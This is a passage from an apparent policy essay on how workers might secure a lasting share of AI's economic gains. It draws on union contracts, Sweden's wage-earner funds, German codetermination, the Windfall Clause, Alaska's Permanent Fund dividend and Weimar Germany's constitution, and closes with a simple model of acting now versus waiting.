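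Besides its rule on source material, the 2023 screenwriters' contract stops studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. Screen actors struck for 118 days that year, and their contract requires studios to get an actor's consent to make a digital copy of the actor, and to pay for it. If a studio invents an AI performer who resembles nobody, it must notify the union and offer to bargain, but the contract sets no payment. Actors therefore have a claim to their own faces and voices, but no fixed claim to the income from software that replaces them. Both contracts ran for three years, so writers and actors had to bargain again in 2026.

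In 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months, video game actors won the right to suspend their consent to new AI-generated performances during strikes. This right is especially useful because a company could otherwise keep producing dialogue in the voices of striking actors.

Dockworkers on the two coasts have taken different approaches to automation. The West Coast union accepted employers' right to automate terminals in its 2008 contract, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (2019). But Air Freight News (2023) reported that resistance to automation was again delaying an agreement. The contract that followed raised pay by 32 percent over six years. On the East and Gulf coasts, dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Their contract bars fully automated equipment and requires new hiring for some semi-automated cranes.

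Marty Manley, a former union organiser, points out in American Compass that American law generally lets a union bargain with only one company at a time. A company that shares its gains from new technology then risks losing business to one that doesn't. The miners', dockworkers' and musicians' unions were unusual in avoiding this problem, because their deals covered most of an industry. Most office workers have no union at all, and The New Republic argues that AI will scatter them before they come to see themselves as a group.

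A guarantee from a single company also depends on that company's ability to pay. In 1984, General Motors started a "jobs bank" that paid workers it no longer needed most of their wages, and the other big American carmakers later did the same. The programs ended in 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler needed a federal bailout.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden in the 1970s had perhaps the strongest labour movement in the world. About four in five workers belonged to unions, and the Social Democrats had led almost every government since 1932. The main union federation, LO, had limited its pay claims at the most profitable companies so that similar work would earn similar wages everywhere. This left those companies' owners with extra profits, and in 1976 LO adopted a plan by its economist Rudolf Meidner to claim those profits.

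Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits to funds controlled by the unions. The companies would keep the cash. If a company earned 10 percent a year on its shareholders' capital, the new shares would add 2 percent annually to the total, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. The Sanders bill would also require companies to issue new shares, but would reach half ownership in one step.

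Meidner's slower approach spared companies a sudden shock but gave owners decades to stop it. The Social Democrats lost the election of September 1976, partly over nuclear power, and had already weakened the plan by the time they returned to office in 1982. On 4 October 1983, business groups organised a protest in Stockholm, where about 75,000 people marched against the plan. During the parliamentary debate that December, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a verse that called the funds crap. Parliament passed a much smaller version of the plan that month.

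The law set up five funds, which bought shares with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. Each could hold no more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. Payments into the funds stopped in 1990. A centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished the funds, and more than 10 billion kronor of their money went to research foundations.

Abolishing the funds did the government little political harm because no worker visibly lost anything. The funds had never paid workers a dividend, so no large group defended them the way American pensioners defend Social Security. Employers had accepted high taxes for decades, but they fought the unions' plan because it would eventually have taken control of their companies. The labour movement was strong enough to pass the law over their objections, but it could not keep the law in force after losing an election.

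### German workers on the board

German unions gained some control over companies without owning any shares. In 1947 the British occupation authorities gave workers half the seats on the boards of Ruhr steel companies, and the unions later feared that the new West German state would take those seats away. More than 90 percent of the metalworkers and miners who voted backed a strike. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated with the unions before a strike began, and in May 1951 parliament passed a law that kept the workers' seats.

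The law covers coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. Workers and shareholders have equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers, and a neutral member breaks ties. A weaker 1976 law covers most other companies with more than 2,000 employees. It gives the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, a second vote to break ties.

This system, called codetermination, has lasted 75 years. It could not save the miners' jobs. German hard coal mines employed about 600,000 people in 1957, and the last mine closed in 2018. But the industry made most of the job cuts through early retirement and transfers instead of compulsory redundancies, and workers' representatives helped plan them. Heavy government subsidies paid for much of this, so board seats alone would not have been enough.

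Giving workers seats on company boards doesn't seem to bring them more money. Manley, who once sat on a steel company's board for a union and favours such seats, cites research finding that they leave pay and output roughly unchanged but increase investment. This is a mixed result for workers worried about automation, because some of that investment goes into machines.

A bigger problem is that workers' right to board seats depends on how many people a company employs. The number of companies under the 1951 law has fallen from over 100 to about 30 as coal and steel have shrunk. None of Germany's codetermination laws would require an AI company with 300 employees to have workers on its board, however many people its software had replaced.

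### Promises by AI companies

Companies can also pledge a share voluntarily, without workers having to strike for it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign contracts now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. A company might agree because it would gain goodwill immediately and pay only later, if at all. This applies the reasoning for acting early to owners instead of workers.

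The paper measures a company's profits against world output. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, a company earning $120 billion a year, which would be among the most profitable in history, would owe nothing. A company earning $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profits. Shared equally, that would be about $45 for each person in the world.

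Enforcing the clause would require someone with both the right and a reason to sue. A charity named in the contract could sue, but a company worth trillions could outspend the charity, move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or reinvest so heavily that it reported little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised many of these problems and treated the proposal as a starting point. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

 

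In 2019, OpenAI created a company to raise money by offering investors a return, but it capped that return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap. It said a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many companies in the field. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also got the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

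Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. For illustration, suppose the capped investors could have claimed $2 trillion in total, leaving aside the extra shares.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

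The nonprofit ends up better off if OpenAI does moderately well but worse off if it does extremely well, which is when people without work would most need the money. The nonprofit's percentage stake also falls whenever the company sells new shares to others.

The cap was meant to benefit humanity, but ordinary people had no right to enforce it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, could have gone to court but negotiated conditions instead, and the foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Investors had more influence because OpenAI needed their money, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on the restructuring.

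### Payments that shrink with the work

What a payment depends on can matter more than its initial size.

| Payment based on | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Miners' pensions in recent decades | Automation and non-union companies |
| Tons mined by union companies | Miners' fund from 1950 | Lower demand and non-union companies |
| A fixed yearly sum | West Coast dock fund | Inflation and growth |
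| Records sold | Musicians' fund | New ways to listen |
| Very large profits | Windfall Clause | Accounting and reinvestment |

The miners began with a royalty on coal, whether men or machines produced it. Their pension plan later relied mainly on contributions for each hour worked. Those hours fell from about 160 million in 1984 to 4.6 million in 2018, by Lorraine Lewis's figures, while American coal output fell by only about a sixth. In 2018, a royalty of roughly 81 cents on every ton mined in the country would have covered all the plan's pension payments. The 1950 royalty of 30 cents a ton would have been worth about $3.10 by then, adjusted for inflation. The industry could have afforded the pensions, but most of the coal came from companies that owed the plan nothing.

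East Coast dockworkers chose a better base for their payments, containerised cargo. Their employers have paid a royalty on it since 1960, so the payments grew as containers replaced workers. By the employers' count, the royalty came to $232 million in 2011, an average of about $15,500 for each eligible worker.

A union bargaining over AI would do best to follow that example and ask for a percentage of revenue or a charge on computing power, because contributions set per human employee would end when those employees were replaced. But either arrangement would cover only the companies that sign it, and a new AI company could start without a union or a contract.

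### The workers who weren't there

The dock agreement of 1960 covered only "present fully registered" men. Below them were the "B men", who took the jobs that registered men left, and casual workers hired by the day. In *B Men and Automation*, Weir (1967) complained that these men and younger union members moved nearly half the cargo that paid for the fund but could not draw on it. Weir was hardly neutral, since he had lost his place on the docks in a 1963 purge of B men, but the agreement's text supports his account of who qualified. B men paid dues but could not vote, while retired members in San Francisco could. The 1966 contract passed there but lost in several other large ports.

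The miners' plan shut out newcomers too, closing to new entrants after 1 January 2012 to save money for people already in it.

Workers who still have bargaining power may not want to use it to help those who have lost it. In the 1950s, recording musicians in Los Angeles objected that their union was sending money they had earned to a fund for other musicians. Some left in 1958 to form a rival union, and the record companies later began paying part of the money directly to the musicians who made the recordings.

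Union leaders answer to current members, which matters more with AI because the people with the most to lose may be those whom employers never hire. A union could bargain for them only if its members were willing to accept less for themselves.

### Why Congress rescued the miners

The miners' benefits outlasted most of the union's power because Congress kept paying for them. A long strike at the Pittston coal company in 1989 led the government to set up a commission on retirees' health care, and a Senate subcommittee heard that more than 120,000 people might lose their benefits. A 1992 law made companies pay for their former workers and added interest from a fund that collects fees from coal operators. The Supreme Court excused one company, Eastern Enterprises, in 1998, but the system survived. Congress added Treasury money in 2006 and extended this support in 2016 and 2017.

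The pension plan was still expected to become insolvent in 2022 or 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Retired United Mine Workers of America Members*. Congress rescued it too in December 2019, and raised the yearly limit on transfers from $490 million to $750 million, as PLANSPONSOR's *American Miners Act Included in Budget Bill* reports.

The miners' legal case was weak. Their union says the 1946 agreement was a federal promise, but the Heritage Foundation points out that John L. Lewis said it settled matters only "for the period of government operation". The Supreme Court's leading opinion also found that the original fund had never guaranteed health care for life. But the miners had a strong political position. They were elderly, many were ill, and they were concentrated in a few states whose senators could hold up other business. They had also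 received the benefits for decades, so refusing them would have meant taking those benefits away.

This supports Pierson's view that a programme can create its own defenders. The small number of miners also helped. Even $750 million was less than 0.02 percent of federal spending in 2019, and taxpayers who still had jobs could cover it without noticing. If AI put most of the country in the miners' position, a rescue would be the largest item in the budget, and the money would have to come mainly from the owners of the machines.

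## Securing a share by law and constitution

The miners' pensions now depend on acts of Congress, which a later Congress could repeal by an ordinary vote. Lawmakers can make a promise harder to undo, for example by writing it into a constitution. But they still have to rely on judges, officials or voters to defend it once the people it benefits have lost their bargaining power.

### From an ordinary law to a treaty

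The table runs roughly from the weakest legal protection to the strongest, though treaties are often weaker in practice than they look.

| Method | How to adopt it | How to undo it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A majority in the legislature and, in the United States, usually the president's signature | The same steps | Courts, until the law changes |
| Independent fund | A statute that gives a separate board money and instructions | A statute that changes the instructions, or new board members | The board, and courts if someone has a right to sue |
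| Supermajority rule | A constitutional amendment, or a legislature's own rules | Change the rule, or find enough votes | The legislature's presiding officer, or courts |
| Constitutional right | An amendment | Another amendment, or judges who interpret the right narrowly | Courts |
| Constitutionally protected fund | An amendment that names the fund and limits what anyone can spend | Another amendment | Courts and auditors |
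| Unamendable clause | Usually only when a country writes a new constitution | Replace the constitution | A constitutional court |
| Treaty | In the United States, the president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Give notice and withdraw | Other governments, or an international tribunal |

An ordinary statute can last a long time. Repealing a federal law usually takes both houses of Congress and the president, so a divided government tends to leave old laws in place. A payment is also more secure if it goes out without a new vote. Unlike the dividend in the Sanders bill, Social Security benefits are paid every month unless Congress acts to stop them.

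An independent fund gives politicians less direct control over the money, but legislators who create its board can also change the board's instructions. In 2001 Ireland set up a National Pensions Reserve Fund, committed 1 percent of national income to it each year and barred withdrawals before 2025. When Irish banks collapsed, parliament amended the law, and by 2011 the fund had put about €20 billion into two of those banks.

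A law that requires a two-thirds vote for its own repeal achieves little, because a later majority can usually repeal that requirement first. The requirement has to be in a constitution, or in rules that legislators are reluctant to break. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, but a simple majority of senators dropped the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Alaska's legislators need a three-quarters vote to use one of the state's savings accounts, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. That requirement is firmer because it is in the state constitution.

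Rules in the US Constitution are much harder to change. Under Article V, an amendment can be proposed by two-thirds of both houses of Congress or by a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the states, though no such convention has ever been held. Three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must then ratify it. Any thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous together have less than 5 percent of the population.

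An amendment to the US Constitution would protect a share of AI's gains once ratified, but workers would struggle to get it ratified. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labour, but only 28 states ratified it. Congress instead restricted child labour by ordinary statute in 1938, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

State constitutions are easier to amend. In Minnesota, an amendment needs approval from a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so leaving the question blank counts as a no (Kritzer, *Election 2026*, 2026). Minnesota also has one of the country's oldest protected funds, a school fund dating from statehood in 1858 (MPR News, *On your ballot*, 2026). The constitution lets schools receive only the fund's interest and dividends. Indivisible Twin Cities, which was campaigning for an amendment on the November 2026 ballot to pay schools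 more, puts this at roughly 2.5 percent of the fund's value a year, even though the fund has recently grown by almost 8 percent a year (*What Constitutional Amendment?*, 2026). For 168 years the limit has kept legislators from spending the fund, but it has also meant that schools receive less than the fund could probably afford to pay.

Article 79 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, allows amendments that have the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. It forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 defines Germany as a "democratic and social federal state". Germans could lawfully remove these principles only by adopting a new constitution. Article 20 also gives them a right to resist anyone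 who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

These principles have helped the poorest Germans, within limits. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on both articles to rule that everyone has a right to a minimum standard of living, and it ordered parliament to recalculate benefits for people without work. After recalculating, parliament raised the monthly payment for a single adult from €359 to €364. In 2019 the court ruled that officials could not cut the benefit by more than 30 percent to punish people who refused work. The court expects the minimum to keep up with social conditions, but parliament sets the amount, and nobody has a right to a particular share of the country's growth.

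No country can rewrite a treaty alone, but most treaties let a country leave. A government that has ratified the International Labour Organization's 1952 convention on social security can withdraw once every ten years with a year's notice. If it stays and breaks the rules, the organisation can do little more than criticise it. Investors have stronger protection under the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. Italy left in 2016, so it still has obligations to some foreign energy investors until 2036. A treaty on AI profits would need a similar clause and would have to give someone outside the government a right to sue.

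### The odds over twenty years

If the chance of repeal in any one year is *p*, the chance that a rule survives *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of repeal each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

If a statute has a 5 percent chance of being repealed each year and a constitutional amendment has a 1 percent chance, the amendment is more than twice as likely to last 20 years. These rates are invented, but they show why a small difference in yearly risk matters for a payment that people will need for the rest of their lives.

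However, the calculation assumes a constant risk, and automation might raise it. Suppose the risk to an amendment is 1 percent a year for ten years, while workers still have leverage, and 10 percent a year for the next ten. The amendment then has about a 32 percent chance of surviving all 20 years, slightly lower than a statute with a steady 5 percent annual risk. Making a rule harder to repeal is therefore most useful if it keeps the risk low after workers lose their leverage.

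A government strong enough to remove a constitutional amendment could presumably repeal a statute as well, so the risks to the two rules wouldn't be independent. With both in place, the chance that at least one survived 20 years would probably be lower than the 88 percent it would be if the risks were constant and independent.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the state's Permanent Fund but not the payments people receive from it. In 1976, when the state expected large oil revenues, voters approved an amendment that puts at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income into the fund. Managers can use the principal only for investments that produce income. To spend it, legislators would need another amendment, which requires two-thirds of each house and a majority of the people voting on it. The fund began with $734,000 and is now worth $91.9 billion, according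 to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". Legislators decided in 1980 to pay residents a dividend. They first based it on how long each person had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court struck that down, so in 1982 they paid everyone $1,000. They then wrote a formula into statute that takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of that amount equally as dividends. If the fund earned $5 billion every year, 630,000 people would receive about $4,200 each.

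Alaska's legislators followed the dividend formula for more than three decades. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, they approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Legislators needed a three-quarters vote to override him, and they never held one. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the formula required.

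Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed an automatic dividend that no governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution bars legislators from reserving revenue in advance for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislators to weigh every programme against the others. The court found that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not money coming out. It ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" unless voters amended the constitution again.

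These are the payments per person, from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, its *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026):

| Year | Payment |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
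| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

Some of these totals include extra money for energy bills, such as $200 in 2026 and, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702*, about $298 in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

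The old formula is still in the statute, but since 2017 legislators have set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In 2026 the formula would have paid about $3,800, and the state House approved the $1,200 payment by 21 votes to 19. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division puts the cost of a $1,000 dividend at $674 million. That is less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state government in its latest financial year.

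More than 600,000 of about 740,000 Alaskans receive the dividend, yet they couldn't stop the cuts. This is some evidence against the theory that programmes create their own defenders. But recipients also want schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax. The fund provides about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, so a larger dividend would mean fewer services, new taxes or less in savings. Legislators who defended the 2026 budget pointed to the extra money for schools and for people with high fuel costs.

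Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, objects that cutting the dividend is a way to avoid taxing people with high incomes, non-residents and oil companies. Poor families lose a larger share of their income when legislators cut the dividend. Keithley campaigns for a larger dividend, but this point is hard to dispute, because a flat cut of $2,600 per person takes the same amount from rich and poor. Alaska has therefore redistributed less without repealing the dividend or touching the fund's principal.

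Alaska may now try to fix this, as governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins intends to seek changes to the constitution's rules on the fund. In 2021 he helped lead a group of legislators that recommended constitutional certainty for the dividend and moving towards giving it half of the money withdrawn from the fund each year. Half of $3.8 billion would be about $2,800 per recipient, which is less than the statute provides for but more than twice what people received in 2026.

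The wording would matter a great deal. A draft of Kreiss-Tomkins's 2022 proposal would have required legislators to pay dividends under a formula "set in law", as Keithley describes it, and they could have reduced the payment by changing that law. A percentage written into the constitution would be safer. Keithley also warns that merging the fund's protected principal with its spendable earnings would let the state keep withdrawing money in years when the fund earned too little, in effect spending the principal. Keithley therefore advises against merging them unless the same amendment protects the dividend.

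### What Weimar Germany promised its workers

In the nine months from November 1918, German workers won an agreement with employers, a legal eight-hour day and social rights in a new constitution. On 15 November, six days after politicians in Berlin proclaimed a republic, the main employers' associations signed a pact with the unions. Employers feared that the revolution would end with the left taking over their companies, according to German History in Documents and Images. Union leaders believed that only a return to normal economic life would hold back the radicals, as the reference entry *Central Working Association* describes.

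*The Stinnes-Legien Agreement* (1918), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, is named after the industrialist Hugo Stinnes and the union leader Carl Legien. Employers recognised the unions, stopped supporting compliant company unions and accepted an eight-hour day with no cut in earnings. Workers would elect a committee in every factory with at least 50 employees. But the agreement could be cancelled with only three months' notice.

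Germany's constitution of August 1919 went further. It guaranteed the freedom to form unions, required the state to organise comprehensive social insurance, and called on workers to help regulate wages "on an equal footing" with employers (German History in Documents and Images, 1919). Another article promised people work, or support if there was none. None of these articles specified an amount of money or a number of hours, and lawyers generally treated the broad social promises as goals for parliament that no individual could enforce in court.

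The promises on working hours were effective at first. In *Postwar Labor Conditions in Germany*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Kuczynski (1925) found that more than four-fifths of the collective agreements in force at the end of each year from 1919 to 1922 set a 48-hour week. Before the war, fewer than half of the workers with such agreements had a week of 54 hours or less, and those were mostly the best-organised workers. The new limit met almost no opposition for a year, but employers began to resist it in the summer of 1920, when a stronger currency hurt their exports.

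By late 1923, hyperinflation had wiped out the unions' savings and unemployment was soaring. The largest union federation had nearly eight million members in 1922 and about four million by the end of 1924. In December 1923 parliament gave the government temporary power to make laws by decree, and on 21 December the government issued a decree on working hours. Employers had pressed for the change, which made ten-hour days legal again, according to German History in Documents and Images. The government didn't have to amend the constitution, because the eight-hour day had never been in it. In May 1924, a union survey found that more than half of the workers it covered were working over 48 hours a week.

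Workers' legal position improved in some ways after that and worsened in others. Parliament created national unemployment insurance in 1927, and state arbitrators kept collective bargaining going when employers and unions couldn't agree. But the last government with a parliamentary majority broke up in March 1930 over who should pay for the unemployed. The chancellors who followed governed largely through the president's emergency powers under Article 48. In December 1931, Heinrich Brüning ordered negotiated wages back to their level of January 1927. His successor, Franz von Papen, cut unemployment insurance benefits by about 23 percent in June 1932 and required recipients to pass a means test after six weeks. That September, Papen allowed employers who hired more staff to pay less than the agreed wage for part of the week.

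Article 48 did not let a president suspend the right to form unions or the duty to provide social insurance, but this made little practical difference. A government could cut benefits deeply and still claim to provide social insurance. With around six million people registered as unemployed in early 1932, unions could hardly threaten a general strike. In May 1933 the Nazis seized the unions' offices, although they never formally repealed the constitution.

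The Depression would have strained any welfare state, and governments that respected their constitutions also cut benefits in those years. Still, the timing is discouraging for anyone who expects law to replace bargaining power. Employers made their largest concessions when they feared revolution, and workers lost ground in 1923 and 1930–32, when they were easiest to replace. The West Germans who wrote the Basic Law left out most of Weimar's long list of social promises. They instead included a brief, unamendable reference to a "social" state and gave a strong court the job of interpreting it.

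### Rights that belong to organisations

Weimar is only one country, and it failed under extreme pressure. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) compared what constitutions promised on six political rights with how governments behaved in 186 countries, using several statistical methods to allow for other differences between countries. Governments treated people better where constitutions protected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, but the study found no such improvement for rights that people exercise individually.

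The proposed explanation is that organisations have both the means and the motive to fight violations of their rights. A person whose speech the police suppress has to find a lawyer, pay for a case and persuade strangers to care, whereas a union already has lawyers, money and members, and its leaders lose their jobs if the government shuts it down. *How constitutional rights matter* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2020) added religious freedom to the rights that work this way, and supplemented the statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. According to Summary, Judgment, organisations can sometimes use these rights even where judges aren't independent, because many authoritarian governments want to appear to follow the rules.

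There are two reasons for caution. A country may protect unions in its constitution because its unions are already strong, and strong unions can defend themselves with or without that protection. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it. Chilton and Versteeg also compare organisational rights to speed bumps, which slow a repressive government but don't stop a determined one.

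A right to an income looks more like the individual rights that did badly. In a separate 2017 study of social rights, Chilton and Versteeg found that countries did not spend significantly more on education and health care after putting rights to them in their constitutions. But courts do sometimes enforce such rights. In 2009 Latvia's government, under pressure from its international lenders, cut pensions by 10 percent, and by 70 percent for pensioners who still worked. The constitutional court struck down the cuts that December, citing the right to social security, and the state repaid the money. The pensioners were a large group, and they had a definite sum to claim, which German workers in 1931 did not.

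The finding on religion is the most encouraging for people who may lose their jobs. Churches can't stop production, yet they seem to defend their rights about as well as unions do. This suggests some of a union's strength comes from its members, money and lawyers, which could survive automation even if strikes no longer worked. A law creating a public dividend could therefore also create an association of recipients, pay for it automatically from the fund and give it the right to sue. A hostile government would then have to defeat an organisation as well as change a law, though it would probably start by trying to cut off the organisation's money.

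### Why a government would obey

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson asked in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) why powerful people obey a constitution that stands in their way. Courts alone can't explain it, because judges have no army to make governments obey them. Levinson argues that constitutions last for the same political reasons as other institutions. He describes several of these reasons, and automation would affect each differently.

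A constitution can help people act together. If everyone knows that cancelling an election is forbidden, millions will recognise the violation at once and expect others to resist it. This protection works only if their resistance would hurt the government, so automation would weaken the protection.

Rival parties may also obey a constitution because each expects to be out of office sometimes. This motive could survive automation, but it would protect the parties more reliably than everyone else. If no major party needed the votes of people living on a dividend, the parties could agree to cut the dividend and still respect each other's rights.

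Finally, an institution becomes hard to replace once people have built their lives and businesses around it. Landlords, shops and banks would come to depend on the money that recipients spent, and some of them would have influence that the recipients lacked. On this reasoning, a statute that the economy has adapted to could be more secure than a constitutional right that nobody uses. This protection would take years to develop, so the payments would have to start well before workers lost their bargaining power.

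Levinson and Benjamin Sachs later pointed out that politicians can also entrench a policy by changing who has political power. A government that weakens unions makes its other policies safer, because the people most likely to reverse them have less power. Laws that help recipients organise would help protect redistribution by strengthening the people most likely to defend it.

In de Figueiredo's model, which Powell restates, weak parties use rigid procedures to protect their policies, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose a party gets 1 point in each period when only its own policy is in force, 0.6 when both parties' policies are in force and nothing when only its rival's is. If both parties expect to govern half the time and care enough about the future, they will leave each other's policies alone, because 0.6 is better than the 0.5 they would average if each repealed the other's policy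 on taking office.

A party that expects to govern only a tenth of the time can't rely on this. Its rival would average 0.9 by overturning everything, leaving the weak party with 0.1. If the weak party could make its policy impossible to overturn, but the extra procedures made the policy 20 percent less valuable, it would average about 0.51. De Figueiredo and a co-author found evidence of this behavior in the timing of American states' administrative procedure acts, which let courts review what agencies do.

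Workers weakened by automation might never return to power. The 0.51 also depends entirely on the model's assumption that a later government can't remove an insulated policy. In Alaska, legislators stopped following the dividend formula without repealing it.

### When owners use the same tools

Constitutional rules can also prevent redistribution. In June 1978, Californians approved Proposition 13, which capped property tax at 1 percent of a property's assessed value and let that value rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the owner sold the property. It also required two-thirds of both houses of the legislature to raise state taxes. Voters adopted it by simple majority and could repeal it the same way, but they never have. In 2020 Californians narrowly rejected a measure that would have taxed most commercial property at its market value.

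Proposition 13 has lasted partly because millions of homeowners benefit from it, and partly because it is easy to enforce. A government complies with a tax limit simply by not charging more, and any taxpayer who receives too large a bill can see the violation. A dividend is harder to enforce because officials must collect money and pay it out every year. If AI companies won a constitutional limit on taxes before workers won a constitutional share, even a large majority might later be unable to fund a basic income.

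Several American states were asking voters in 2026 to raise the threshold for passing constitutional amendments (Lopez, 2026, *Some states will ask voters to make it harder to pass constitutional amendments*). Higher thresholds would protect a dividend already in a state's constitution but make a new one harder to add.

Courts have often sided with owners. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax that fell mainly on the rich, and supporters needed until 1913 to amend the Constitution. In 1905 the court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week. In Weimar Germany, the constitution's social articles remained mostly aspirations, while the highest civil court interpreted the guarantee of private property broadly and awarded owners compensation for new kinds of regulation.

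A compulsory transfer of AI shares would face a similar challenge in the United States, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. In 2024, the Supreme Court also left open whether Congress can tax gains on assets that their owners haven't sold. Supporters of a public fund can reduce the risk by specifying amounts and giving recipients a right to sue, so that judges have less to interpret. Some risk would remain, because politicians choose the judges and wealthy people have more influence over which politicians win.

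Entrenchment also binds people who had no part in the decision. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that earlier generations also leave improvements behind, and those who enjoy them may fairly inherit some obligations. Jefferson's objection is serious for detailed policies, because today's voters know little about an economy run by machines and could entrench the wrong ones.

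This concern is less serious for a rule that gives each later generation an equal claim and lets that generation decide how to use the money. Without such a rule, later generations would still inherit a distribution of property they never chose. They could change it by an ordinary vote, but only if their votes still controlled the government.

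## Acting now, waiting or setting a trigger

A country that wants to share AI's gains can write the rules now or wait until it knows what AI has done to jobs. It can also set a trigger by passing a law now that takes effect only if some measure, such as the unemployment rate, crosses a chosen level.

The main reason to hurry is that workers may lose their leverage faster than a country can legislate. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, while supporters of the US federal income tax needed 18 years to amend the Constitution. Some options also get worse with time, because shares in AI companies cost more once they have succeeded, the companies' owners have more money to spend on lobbying, and a fund that starts later has fewer years to grow.

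A few workers have unusual leverage now. Samsung Electronics makes memory chips for AI data centres. In 2026 its union planned an 18-day strike, then suspended it when officials intervened at the last minute (Tilo, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 2026). South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said afterwards that AI's benefits "must also go to the public".

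The main reason to wait is that nobody knows how large the shock will be. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Free Systems, cites a survey of economists about what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. They expected unemployment of only 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050, but their forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 percent. The top of that range is close to today's American figure, and the bottom would mean tens of millions fewer people in the labour force.

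### The odds of succeeding later

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that workers' bargaining power collapses. If it does and nobody has secured a share of AI's gains, people lose 100 units. Acting now prevents that loss but causes a loss of 10 units whether or not bargaining power collapses, because people who write rules before they understand the new economy will write clumsy ones.

If people wait, they might still be able to secure a share once their leverage starts to go. If they would succeed half the time, waiting costs 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15 on average, so they should act now. If they would succeed 80 percent of the time, waiting costs only 6, so they should wait. In general, acting now is better if

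$$p(1-s)L > c$$

where *p* is the chance of a collapse, *s* is the chance that later action would succeed, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of acting early. Here is how far each number would have to move, on its own, to change the first answer from acting to waiting:

| | In the example | Waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that leverage collapses | 30% | Below 20% |
| Chance that later action succeeds | 50% | Above 67% |
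| Loss if nothing is secured | 100 | Below 67 |
| Cost of acting early | 10 | Above 15 |

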